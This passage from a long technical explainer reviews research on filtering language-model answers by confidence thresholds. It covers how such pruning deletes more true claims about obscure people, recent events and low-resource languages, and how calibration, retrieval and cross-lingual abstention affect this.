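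The main drawback of group-specific thresholds is that each group needs its own labelled data. The formula for k requires at least 9 checked answers in a group for a 90% guarantee and at least 19 for a 95% guarantee. With fewer, the only way to meet the guarantee is to delete everything. In practice, many more answers are needed. When Liu and Wu repeated the experiment with 683 people, 546 of them in the calibration set, group-specific thresholds did not improve reliability within subgroups. They suspect that the subgroups had become too small.

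The procedure becomes even more complicated when a person belongs to several groups. One of Liu and Wu's methods starts from a single threshold, finds the subgroup with the largest miss, recalculates its threshold, and repeats. It weights each miss by the size of the subgroup, so it corrects a small subgroup only if the miss is large. The system must also identify which group a new question belongs to, and page views or Wikidata facts can't be used for a person who has no entry.

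A threshold can adapt to each question without group labels. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict from a question's text how strict the filter should be. The system divides each claim's uncertainty score by that prediction and applies one threshold to the results. In a test with Mistral 7B, they calibrated on questions about inventions and landmarks together. An ordinary single threshold was too strict for inventions and too lax for landmarks, while the adaptive one came closer to the target for both.

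The formal guarantee still holds only on average, and training the predictor used 30% of the data. The researchers generated 300 answers for each of eight categories because smaller samples would not have given stable estimates. The categories are topics rather than levels of fame, so the result shows that a single threshold can work unevenly for reasons other than obscurity. It does not show that a network could recognize an obscure person from a name in a question.

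Mohri and Hashimoto tried a simpler way to make deletion more even, replacing each claim's score with its rank within its own answer so that the filter removed a similar share of claims from every answer. This deleted more claims overall. Equalizing the share removed is also the wrong goal here, because a mostly correct biography of a famous person would lose about as large a share of its claims as a biography full of errors.

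### Keeping the claims and lowering the promise

Cherian and colleagues also tried setting how much text to keep and letting the guaranteed reliability vary from answer to answer, rather than setting the reliability and accepting whatever text was left. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, guaranteeing a 90% chance of no false claims required deleting almost the entire answer. Lowering the guarantee to 63% allowed almost all of it to stay.

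They tested this on several thousand medical questions, aiming to keep at least 70% of the claims in each answer. Most answers met that aim, with promises ranging from 50% to 85%. The promises were also well calibrated against the study's labels. For biographies, the aim was to keep at least 80% of the claims, and the promise depended on the person's page views. An obscure person's biography could then stay nearly complete, with a weaker promise if necessary.

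This method keeps true claims that a fixed guarantee would delete, but it leaves readers with more checking to do, because a 60% guarantee about a whole answer doesn't identify which claims are doubtful. For biographies, the guarantee is also harder to interpret because it allows up to three false claims. The method helps only if the product displays the percentage and readers take it into account. A company that kept the extra claims but hid the weaker guarantee would publish more errors about obscure people.

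Better confidence scores let more claims through without weakening the guarantee. On the medical questions, Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible. At a fixed guarantee of 90%, average claim retention rose from 24% with the frequency score alone to 39% with the combination, which still removed an average of 61% of claims. The training gave every retained claim equal weight, whatever its subject, so most of the gain could in principle go to subjects where true claims are already easy to recognize.

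### When new answers differ from the calibration set

Each of these guarantees depends on new answers resembling the calibration set. In one test of what happens when they don't, Chen and colleagues set thresholds for several small open models using claims that GPT-4 had written and Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. The share of answers without false claims could fall below the target, and for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B it fell furthest on mathematics. Filtering with some scores based on reference documents still met the target for that model, but it removed many more true claims and did not consistently meet the target for other models. A company that changes its model therefore needs a new calibration set, even if its users ask the same questions.

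In a second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in new answers with plausible false ones. Reliability dropped sharply as the share rose. They then added false claims to the calibration set as well. When its proportion of false claims matched that of the new answers, reliability returned to its target, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers came out empty.

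The false claims in this test were artificial, but a similar problem arises when a developer calibrates mostly on famous subjects and users then ask about obscure ones. The new drafts contain more plausible errors than the calibration set, so the threshold is too low. Calibrating separately on obscure subjects would raise it but would probably produce more empty answers. Because the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual, Chen and colleagues also report the *non-empty rate*, the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Reporting this rate separately for famous and obscure subjects would show how often a group-specific guarantee is met with an empty answer. Their data included 198 lesser-known people, but they used that set to test how well models write with and without reference documents, not to test pruning.

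### How Wikipedia's gaps enter the threshold

The procedure treats the labels in the calibration set as correct. In both large biography studies, a program assigned those labels and counted a claim as true only if Wikipedia supported it. Liu and Wu used a copy of Wikipedia from April 2023. Chen and colleagues told their labelling model to mark a claim false if the reference text did not support it well or if the case was ambiguous. Under such rules, a true claim that the reference source omits is labelled false.

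In the example of nine biographies, the threshold was 0.75 because that was the eighth-lowest safe value. Suppose the biography with that value also contains a true claim that scores 0.94 but does not appear in Wikipedia. The claim is labeled an error, so the biography's lowest safe threshold rises to 0.95. The eighth-lowest value is now 0.90, and every new answer loses its claims that score between 0.75 and 0.90, including those that Wikipedia would confirm. With group-specific thresholds, the famous group's threshold would stay at 0.45, while the obscure group's would rise from 0.90 to 0.95.

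One label has this much influence only because the example is so small. In a set of thousands, such labels would have to be common to move the threshold noticeably. They are probably most common for obscure people, whose Wikipedia articles tend to be short. A single threshold spreads the effect over all subjects, while group-specific thresholds concentrate it on the people Wikipedia covers least.

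Medical questions can have the same problem. Cherian and colleagues counted a claim as true only if a reference answer supported it, and language models wrote many of those answers. Correct advice that the reference answer left out would count as an error. This caution is defensible because unsupported medical advice can do harm, but the resulting guarantee is for agreement with the reference answer, which is only indirect evidence of truth.

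Labels can also be wrong in other ways. Liu and Wu's program accepted the claim that the work of Anaximander, an early Greek philosopher, "has survived to the present day", although only a fragment of it has. Programs that search for a few relevant passages may miss support in a long article, which would affect famous people more. Human labellers also disagree. Two graduate students who labelled the same 200 claims for Chen and colleagues agreed on 73% of them.

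These problems complicate Cherian and colleagues' main result. Some of the apparent errors in the biographies of obscure people may have been true claims missing from Wikipedia, in which case the single threshold was less uneven than it seemed. Cherian and colleagues did not count these claims. Either way, pruning removed more from those biographies, and if many of the labels were wrong, it removed more true claims than the labels suggest.

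Mohri and Hashimoto recorded "unverifiable" and "false" as separate labels before counting both as errors. A developer with such labels could calculate the threshold twice, once counting unverifiable claims as errors and once leaving them out, to estimate how much of the deletion results from missing documentation.

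## Obscure subjects and recent events

The biography experiments sorted people by the page views of their Wikipedia articles, which only roughly indicate how much of a model's training text is about them. When that text is public, researchers can count the relevant documents instead. Those counts help explain why models get obscure facts wrong. But pruning removes content based on confidence, so its effect depends on whether confidence falls along with accuracy. Recent events pose a similar problem, even when their subjects are famous, because little has been written about the events when training ends.

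### Document counts and recall

During training, a model predicts each next token in its documents, and each prediction slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. When thousands of documents state the same fact in different wordings, each one adjusts the parameters again. A fact that appears in only one document may change them very little, and later text about similar subjects can overwrite that change.

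*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect with trivia questions. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, it counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. The counts are approximate, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question.

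To test whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers measured how accurately people answered the questions. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also retrained a smaller model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that the documents themselves improve recall.

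Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects whose page views vary widely. GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, answered 35% correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 about the least popular subjects. Much smaller open models answered 15% to 16% of those 4,000 correctly, so extra size mostly helped with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions about rare subjects well.

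The gap persisted in the next generation of models. *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested 31 models on questions drawn equally from the most-viewed and least-viewed quarters of subjects. GPT-4 did best, with 66% correct, but it still did much worse on the least-viewed quarter. Models also did worse on dates and numbers than on names, so the wrong birth year in the Wilson draft was a typical mistake.

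### Facts that are stored but not recalled

A model may answer wrongly because it never stored the fact, or because it stored the fact but failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes for 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the missing name or date. To test recall, they removed the text and asked about the fact in both directions, such as where Oasis played their first show and which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They worded the question two ways in each direction, which made four questions per fact. The model answered each question eight times, and a fact counted as recalled only if most of the answers to every question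 were right.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show that its difficulty with rare facts was mainly in recalling them. "Thinking" means that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. The figures in the last row are those in the row above plus the reported gains.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages | Facts from the least-viewed fifth |
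|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

These results are more favorable than the early extrapolations suggested, but they matter for pruning because the recall test resembles a frequency score. For 37% of the stored rare facts, compared with 15% of popular facts, Gemini 3 Pro gave the right answer no more than half the time on at least one of the four questions. A filter that asked such a question repeatedly and kept only clear-majority answers would delete the right answer, even though the model had stored it. This is an inference, since Calderon and colleagues did not prune anything, and some of the failures occurred only when they asked the question in reverse.

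Thinking also made correct answers more consistent across attempts, so it should raise the frequency scores of true claims. But 10% to 20% of the facts were accessible only with thinking. A developer who allowed thinking for the draft but turned it off for the repeated answers to save money would probably delete those facts.

One large study found no drop in accuracy for less familiar subjects. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 100 million short statements from GPT-4.1. A program had collected them by asking the model for facts about one subject, then about each new subject those facts named, and so on in layers. Subjects in later layers were less likely to have a Wikidata entry, but accuracy stayed at around 75% when another model checked 100 statements from each layer against web search results.

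The difference may arise because PopQA questions require a particular fact, whether or not the model can supply it, while GPT-4.1 could state whatever it could most easily produce about each subject. Pruning also acts on claims that the model selected itself, so error rates on set questions may overstate how many errors a draft about an obscure subject contains. However, the biographies in the earlier experiments did become less reliable as page views fell.

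### Facts that appear once in the training text

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argue that some errors about rare facts follow from statistics alone, even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, which a model cannot work out from any rule or pattern. Birthdays and the name of the architect of the Ojai City Hall are arbitrary in this sense, but arithmetic is not.

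Suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays. Forty famous people appear 20 times each and 200 other people appear once each, so the seen-once share is 200 ÷ 1,000, or 20%. If someone removes one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't mention that person's birthday. By the same reasoning, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source should be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

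A model that reproduces the mix of statements in real text will therefore devote about 20% of its birthday statements to birthdays it never saw. It can only guess at the dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of those statements will be false. In general:

**Share of false statements** ≥ seen-once share − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections would be too large to ignore for 1,000 statements, but they shrink as the training text grows and as the number of possible wrong answers increases. "Miscalibration" here measures how far a model's probabilities of generating statements depart from how often such statements occur in real text, a slightly different meaning from the one used for confidence scores.

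More training text does not necessarily remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala point out that developers delete duplicate documents, and that in many kinds of data the share of items appearing only once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) describes the relation as a way to estimate error rates from simple counts if the model is well calibrated.

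Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple word-prediction models on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts seen only once in training rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to 50%. Language models trained on biographies showed the same trend. Repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy. The repetition worsened calibration, as intended, by concentrating probability on well-learned facts.

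The argument covers only a model's initial training, so it does not prove that every model must make these errors. Kalai and Vempala note that later training can reduce errors but leave the model less well calibrated. The argument also gives no statistical reason to expect errors about facts that appear several times in the training data.

The argument is partly reassuring about pruning. If a model never saw a person's birthday and spreads its guesses over the whole year, each date gets a very low score. Pruning these guesses removes a true claim only about once in 365 times. Pruning does more harm when the model stored a fact but recalls it unreliably, as in Calderon and colleagues' tests. Claims about such facts can also get low scores, and many of them are true.

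### Does confidence fall with accuracy?

PopQA originally counted only right answers, so a model lost nothing by guessing. Newer tests such as *AA-Omniscience* (2025) penalize wrong guesses more than abstentions, which rewards models that are less confident when they are likely to be wrong. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to PopQA. It compared the third of facts whose answers had the most Wikipedia page views with the third whose answers had the fewest, and asked two small OpenAI models to state their confidence. A model could reply "I don't know", but then had to give its best guess, so the researchers could also count the right answers it withheld.

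The table shows results from a prompt that offered a point for a right answer and deducted one for a wrong answer. The last column is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect calibration.

| Model | Facts | Wrong answers, including best guesses | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Common | 40% | 0.07 |
| GPT-5 mini | Rare | 70% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | Common | 46% | 0.26 |
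| GPT-4o mini | Rare | 79% | 0.48 |

Both models were less accurate on rare facts, and their confidence did not fall enough to match. GPT-4o mini was right on only 35% of the rare-fact questions it attempted, with a calibration gap of 0.58. A gap that large implies that the model was mostly overconfident, with an average confidence of around 0.9. A threshold of 0.8 would therefore remove few of these answers, right or wrong.

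Scores based on repeated answers can err the other way. In the biographies that Zhang and colleagues checked, these scores indicated much more uncertainty about people whose pages get few views. That helps to catch errors, but it also risks pruning true claims that the model recalls unreliably.

Zong and colleagues also come close to measuring how many true claims survive, though they tested abstention on single questions. In a second prompt, they awarded 0.4 points for "I don't know" and added a list of principles about truthfulness. GPT-4o mini then withheld 72% of its wrong answers about rare facts and still gave 85% of its right ones. For common facts, the figures were 58% and 81%, so the extra caution did not remove a larger share of right answers about rare facts. It did with GPT-5 mini, which gave a smaller share of its right answers than under the first prompt, by about 18 percentage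 points for rare facts and 14 for common ones. The researchers did not calculate margins of error for these shares, and the two models' results point in opposite directions, so they do not establish a general bias either way.

How often a model declines to answer can also depend on whether its training text covered the subject, rather than on how well known the subject is. The developers of Baguettotron-MoE, a small model, generated all its training text from a chosen set of Wikipedia articles. In *It's All Training* (2026), the model declined to answer for about 20% of the subjects from that set and 67% of subjects outside it, although the two groups had similar page views. OLMoE, an open model used for comparison, declined for only 7% of the outside subjects.

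Developers can correct overconfidence by adding popularity to the confidence score. Ni and colleagues did this for six older models, using signals such as how often the subject and the answer appear together in Wikipedia. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.77 to 0.25, and the average calibration gap fell from 0.36 to 0.05. But with this method, rarity counts as evidence against a claim. A filter using these scores could lower the score of a true claim about Zelma Wilson because few pages mention her.

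### Recent events and outdated facts

Developers stop collecting training text on a particular date, the *training cutoff*. Coverage declines well before then, because people keep writing about an event for years after it happens. Ghosh and colleagues found 2.7 million dates among GPT-4.1's statements. The most common year was 2020, four years before the model's cutoff of June 2024, and the number of dates dropped steeply near the cutoff. The model gave 232 death dates that fell in 2024, few of them in the later months.

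A famous person's recent death can be as rare in the training text as an obscure person's birthday. Kalai and Vempala similarly note that other documents usually cite a research article many times, but an article published just before the training cutoff may appear only once. A model without retrieval cannot recall an event that happened after the cutoff. It may leave the event out of its draft, so the filter would have nothing to delete.

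Changed facts are a harder case because an outdated answer can look just like a reliable one. Suppose a city elects a new mayor three months before the training cutoff. The training text has 900 documents that name the previous mayor and 30 that name the new one. When asked ten times who the mayor is, the model names the previous mayor nine times and the new one once. The frequency scores are 0.9 and 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps the outdated claim and deletes the current one.

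Outdated answers agree with each other because they were once correct and many documents support them, whereas invented answers tend to vary. Token probability and stated confidence could also favor an outdated answer, since the former mayor's name is more familiar. A draft that mentioned both mayors would at least alert readers to a possible change, but pruning the new mayor's name would remove that warning.

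The calibration set can reinforce the mistake. Liu and Wu's labels came from an April 2023 copy of Wikipedia. With labels like these, a statement naming someone who took office that May as the current mayor would count as false, and one naming the predecessor would count as true. A developer who reused such labels later would be setting a threshold that protects outdated claims.

It is unclear how often this happens. None of the studies of confidence described above separated facts that had changed from facts that had not. Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that do not change, so their high storage rates do not apply to current officeholders or sports records. Weak evidence comes from Ghosh and colleagues, who found that about 68% of GPT-4.1's statements about sports and 69% of those about business were true, compared with 76% for locations. They note that knowledge in the first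 two areas is more numerical and time-sensitive, but they did not measure the model's confidence in these statements.

### What retrieval can repair

Retrieval helps most with facts that models recall worst. When Kandpal and colleagues gave older models a paragraph containing the answer, accuracy rose sharply, and the models did better on rare questions than on common ones. Mallen and colleagues found that a small open model with retrieval outperformed GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions. For popular subjects, retrieval sometimes made large models less accurate, because the retrieved passage could mislead them on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

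Kandpal and colleagues found that the search itself, a standard keyword search, was somewhat less reliable for facts that fewer documents covered. Both studies searched a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so they test retrieval on subjects that an encyclopedia covers and provide little evidence about recent events.

*LLMpedia* (2026) examined subjects that Wikipedia does not cover. The researchers had GPT-5 mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles and checked a random sample of 1,000. Wikipedia covered 567 of the sampled subjects. It supported 68% of the claims in those articles and contradicted 1%, and the researchers could not verify about 30%. A web search found usable evidence for 311 of the 433 subjects that Wikipedia did not cover. In those 311 articles, the web supported 58% of the claims and contradicted fewer than 1%, and the researchers could not verify 42%.

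A filter that required documentary support would have deleted 42% of the claims about the 311 less-documented subjects, and every claim about the 122 subjects for which the search found no usable evidence. Very few of the deleted claims would have been demonstrably false. Many could still be false, because a search is less likely to find evidence against a false claim about someone few people have written about. The study therefore shows that retrieval leaves many claims about obscure subjects unchecked, but it does not show how many true claims a filter would delete.

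*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that rare facts pose a further difficulty when the few pages that cover them disagree. For recent events, old pages often disagree with new ones. In the mayor example, a search might return seven pages that name the previous mayor and one that names the new one. As with the ferry tolls, a checker that averages over the pages would favor the previous mayor, and a conservative one would reject both names. A checker that gave more weight to recent pages could keep the right name if the pages had reliable dates, but it would also give more weight to the first reports of a breaking story, which are often the least accurate.

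## Languages with little training text

The amount of training text about a subject can differ greatly between languages. There may be thousands of pages about a Bangladeshi novelist in Bengali and very few in English, while many other subjects have more text in English. Models are also worse at reading and writing a language if they were trained on little text in it.

If a model has less information to draw on when asked in Swahili, its drafts contain more false claims, and a good filter should remove them. If the model is also less confident about its true claims, a filter with a fixed threshold deletes more of those too. And if the model's confidence separates true claims from false ones less well, the filter deletes the wrong claims wherever the developer sets the threshold.

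### One threshold in 51 languages

The most direct evidence comes from *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which tested three models that sort a message into one of 59 categories and give each category a probability. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and the others came from Microsoft and Perplexity. Each model received 1,000 short voice-assistant requests in 51 languages, and the study accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.9. GPT-6 Luna correctly recognized a request for the time in English (0.98), Swahili (0.52) and Javanese (0.30), but only the English answer had a high enough probability to be accepted.

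The share of correct answers that pass corresponds to retention of true claims. It was 72% in English and 51% in Swahili for GPT-6 Luna, 82% and 54% for Microsoft's model, and 85% and 65% for Perplexity's. When a model answered the same request correctly in both English and another language, the English answer still passed more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points on average.

The filtering was stricter for Javanese, where 27% of requests passed, than for English, where 59% did. GPT-6 Luna's accepted answers were still wrong more often in Javanese (8.1%) than in English (5.1%).

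A standard calibration check did not reveal the problem for GPT-6 Luna, whose calibration error in every language was within 1.8 points of its error in English. A model's confidence scores can match its accuracy in two languages and still be lower in one of them. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time in one language and scores every answer 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.9 would delete all its answers in that language.

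Translators had produced the other versions from English, so awkward wording might have lowered the scores. To test this, the researchers compared 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages with human translations into English. The English translations passed more often than the originals, by 25 to 33 points among requests answered correctly in both versions.

Setting a separate threshold for each language did not close the gap. With every threshold set to allow 5% errors, the models' acceptance rate was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. Part of this difference reflects the models' lower accuracy in those languages. A shortage of labelled data was another obstacle, as it was for small groups of people in the biography experiments. With 300 labelled requests per language, a procedure designed to meet the 5% limit with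 90% confidence found a usable threshold in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, but only 11% for GPT-6 Luna.

Sorting requests is much simpler than writing a biography, so these percentages may not apply to claims in long answers.

### Less accurate, but not always less confident

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined eight families of open models in more than 100 languages. The table shows results for two of them on exam questions in English and 14 other languages. The last column is the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

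| Model | Language | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | English | 61% | 5 points | 0.80 |
| LLaMA3 | Average of the others | 41% | 23 points | 0.64 |
| Aya | English | 57% | 21 points | 0.75 |
| Aya | Average of the others | 45% | 27 points | 0.68 |

Both models were less accurate outside English. LLaMA3, whose developers concentrated on English, was underconfident in other languages, while Aya, which its developers designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. In a later test across all 15 languages, LLaMA3's average confidence was 36% and its accuracy was 43%, while Aya's average confidence was 77% and its accuracy was 49%. A fixed confidence threshold would therefore tend to delete right answers from LLaMA3 and keep wrong ones from Aya.

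In all eight model families, confidence was 6 to 16 points less reliable at ranking right answers above wrong ones outside English. Whether a fixed threshold deletes more in other languages depends on the model, but in all of these models its deletions would be less accurate.

Some of the accuracy gap may come from the test itself. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers found major defects, mostly in the translations, in 38 of the 144 items they inspected from the same collection of exam questions. They also found that an automated grader reduced the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8, because it accepted many wrong answers. A developer using such a grader to label a calibration set could set the Hindi threshold too low.

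The language of the checking prompt had a smaller effect. Yeom and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed only the language in which they asked the model whether the answer was correct. This moved the calibration error of P(True) by up to 4 points.

A model processes text through a stack of layers, and its confidence scores normally come from the last one. Zhou and colleagues found that, outside English, layers shortly before the last gave better-calibrated scores, perhaps because the final layers adapt mainly to English. They partly corrected the scores by identifying the better layers for each language and averaging their probabilities. LLaMA3's calibration error fell from 22 points to 6, and its ranking score rose from 0.64 to 0.73. Aya's calibration error fell from 24 points to 11, but its ranking did not improve. The gain was smaller on open-ended factual questions, where LLaMA3's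 calibration error outside English fell only from 26 points to 21. The method needs access to the model's internal activity and some labelled questions in each language.

Another approach is to train a small program on a model's internal activity in one language and use it in others. Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) found in *Shared Doubt* that this often worked without new labels, but less well the more the new language differed from the training language.

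Few studies score individual claims in several languages. In *MUCH*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025) scored 20,751 claims from short answers and found that current methods worked better in English than in French, Spanish or German. They attribute this to the entailment checkers behind some of the scores, which are stronger in English. All four languages have plenty of training text, so the study does not show what happens in Swahili or Bengali.

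### Biographies in Spanish, Arabic and Bengali

No published study appears to have pruned long answers in several languages and counted the true claims deleted in each. The closest evidence comes from *An Analysis of Multilingual FActScore* (Vu, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro wrote biographies in three languages. Native speakers judged each claim in 32 biographies per language, using any source on the internet. Gemini Pro then checked the same claims against either passages from the Wikipedia article in that language or web search results.

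The table shows what would have remained of GPT-4's biographies if a filter had removed every claim that the checker rejected. The researchers did not delete any claims, so these figures are calculated from their counts.

| Language | Retention of true claims, Wikipedia | Remaining error rate, Wikipedia | Retention of true claims, web search | Remaining error rate, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
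| Spanish | 74% | 1% | 91% | 2% |
| Arabic | 78% | 2% | 90% | 7% |
| Bengali | 54% | under 1% | 89% | 1% |

A filter that checked claims against Wikipedia would have deleted almost half of the true claims in Bengali and about a quarter of those in Spanish. Most of the Bengali loss came from gaps in Wikipedia. Native speakers found support for 61% of GPT-4's claims when they could consult only one Bengali Wikipedia page, compared with 97.5% when they could use the whole internet. Using web search instead of Wikipedia nearly removed the difference between the languages, but it let through more errors in Arabic.

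The study has no English biographies for comparison, and both models are now old. Retention also doesn't account for claims the models never wrote. In a larger set from the same study, GPT-4's biographies averaged 81 claims in Spanish and 46 in Bengali.

### Using other languages to decide when to abstain

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested seven existing abstention methods on Aya-13B, an older multilingual model. They measured how often the model made the right decision, either answering when its answer was correct or abstaining when it would have been wrong. This share was 8.4 points lower on average in languages with little training text. Asking the model to state its confidence failed most visibly, because it gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

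Feng and colleagues then had the model review its own answer in three languages related to the question's language, and use those reviews to decide whether to abstain. With both Aya-13B and GPT-4, this worked better than English reviews for languages with little training text. On exam questions, GPT-4 made the right decision 68% of the time, compared with 62% with English reviews.

Reviews can be wrong, so Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *CausalAbstain*, had the model make its decision several times with and without the reviews in each language. Their method uses the reviews only if they change the decisions enough, and then takes a majority vote. They tested three models on two sets of questions in eight languages. The method beat the best earlier one in four of the six combinations of model and question set, by an average of 3.5 points. The average gain across all six, including the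 two it lost, was about 2 points.

Another method looks for agreement between answers in different languages. Duwal (2025), in *MKA*, used it on multiple-choice questions in four steps:

1. A translation program translates the question and its options into six other languages.
2. The model answers separately in each language, and the program translates the answers back.
3. The system picks the answer that is most similar to all the others.
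4. It calculates an agreement score for that answer and abstains if the score is below a threshold.

**Agreement score** = sum of (weight × similarity to the chosen answer) over the other answers ÷ number of other answers

Answers with a similarity above 0.8 get a weight of 1.5 and the rest get a weight of 1, so the score can exceed 1.

Duwal reports that the best score rose by 71% in Bengali (from 0.245 to 0.420), 21% in Indonesian, 20% in Swahili and 16% in English. It fell by 12% in Japanese and by 25% in Yoruba, possibly because the translation program was weak in Yoruba. Each result comes from only 200 questions.

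The gains also look larger than they are because the starting figure and the new score measure different things. The starting figure is plain accuracy, while the new score is the share of questions the model either answered correctly or correctly declined to answer, multiplied by the share it answered. A model with 24.5% accuracy that withheld a random quarter of its answers would raise its score from 0.245 to about 0.279, even though the answers it gave would be no more accurate.

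### A fact recorded only in Bengali

Relying on agreement across languages could disadvantage facts that only local sources record. Suppose a weaver named Rahima founded a market in a Bangladeshi town, and only Bengali newspapers reported it. A multiple-choice question about the founder lists four names, including that of a famous statesman. When asked in Bengali, the model picks Rahima.

Duwal's system would instead query the model in, for example, English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Portuguese, and would not count the Bengali answer. Suppose we assume that identical names have a similarity of 1 and different names 0.2. If the model picks the statesman in five languages and Rahima in one, the statesman's agreement score is (4 × 1.5 + 0.2) ÷ 5 = 1.24. The thresholds that worked best in Duwal's tests were between 0.58 and 0.70, so the system would confidently give the wrong name.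 If no name appeared more than twice, the score would be at most (1.5 + 4 × 0.2) ÷ 5 = 0.46, and the system would abstain. In both cases, the reader would not get the answer the model could give in Bengali.

The score depends on which languages the system asks in. If it asked in neighboring languages whose newspapers had covered the market, and four of the six answers were "Rahima", that answer would score 0.98 and pass.

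Duwal's experiments cannot show how often this happens, because the questions were translated from an English-language exam and the answers are probably available in English. For Bengali questions, the set of languages that included English scored only slightly higher on average (0.36) than a set of languages with little training text (0.35), which is a reassuring sign.

Vu and colleagues' results suggest that the best language to consult depends on the subject. For well-known local people, the Spanish and Arabic Wikipedias were better references than the English one. The English Wikipedia was better than the Bengali one for every kind of person, but it was less reliable on local people than on international ones.

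### Reasoning in English and translating into it

A simpler fix is to have the model reason in English. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of measuring uncertainty in 22 languages, using multiple-choice questions that the models reasoned about at length. When the questions stayed in the original language but the models reasoned in English, the gap between languages with much and little training text closed. The researchers infer that models mostly understand languages with little training text but have difficulty writing them. Probability-based scores worked best for smaller models and stated confidence worked best for larger ones, so the failure of stated confidence that Feng and colleagues saw may not apply to larger models.

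Other work gives more reason to doubt that models understand the questions. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that considered several meanings of a Swahili question in its reasoning but showed no doubt in its final answer. A confidence score based only on that answer would miss the uncertainty. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) found that models generally reason better in English, but that translating the question sometimes introduces errors they would probably have avoided in the original language.

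Yao and colleagues tested translation by converting all 50,000 non-English requests into English before giving them to the models. At a threshold of 0.9, English's advantage in acceptance among requests answered correctly in both versions fell from 8.6–11.7 points to 0.8–1.4. The share of Swahili requests that GPT-6 Luna accepted rose from 36% to 58%, almost the same as in English, while errors among those it accepted rose from 5.8% to 7.1%. Khmer benefited less, with 45% accepted. When the researchers set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, the share of requests accepted was still 7 to 14 points higher in English.

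Most of these requests were everyday commands that need no local knowledge. Translating the question about the market would require the model to recall in English something it learned only in Bengali, and Duwal cites earlier evidence that models do not reliably use in one language what they learned in another. A filter could score each claim in both languages and keep it if either score passed. That would keep more local facts but also give each false claim a second chance to pass, so the developer would need to recalibrate the threshold.

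## Minority accounts and contested questions

The Bengali example concerned a fact that few sources record. Sources can also record a fact but disagree about it. If a draft gives both versions, a filter may keep the common one and delete the other, so readers never learn of the disagreement. The same can happen with opinions, most of which can't be checked against a record.

### Facts that sources report differently

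Some websites say Mother Teresa was born on August 26, 1910, and others say August 27. *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduces ElephantBench, a test of 1,094 questions about facts like this, each with at least two documented answers. It measures whether a model can recall every documented answer to a question without looking anything up.

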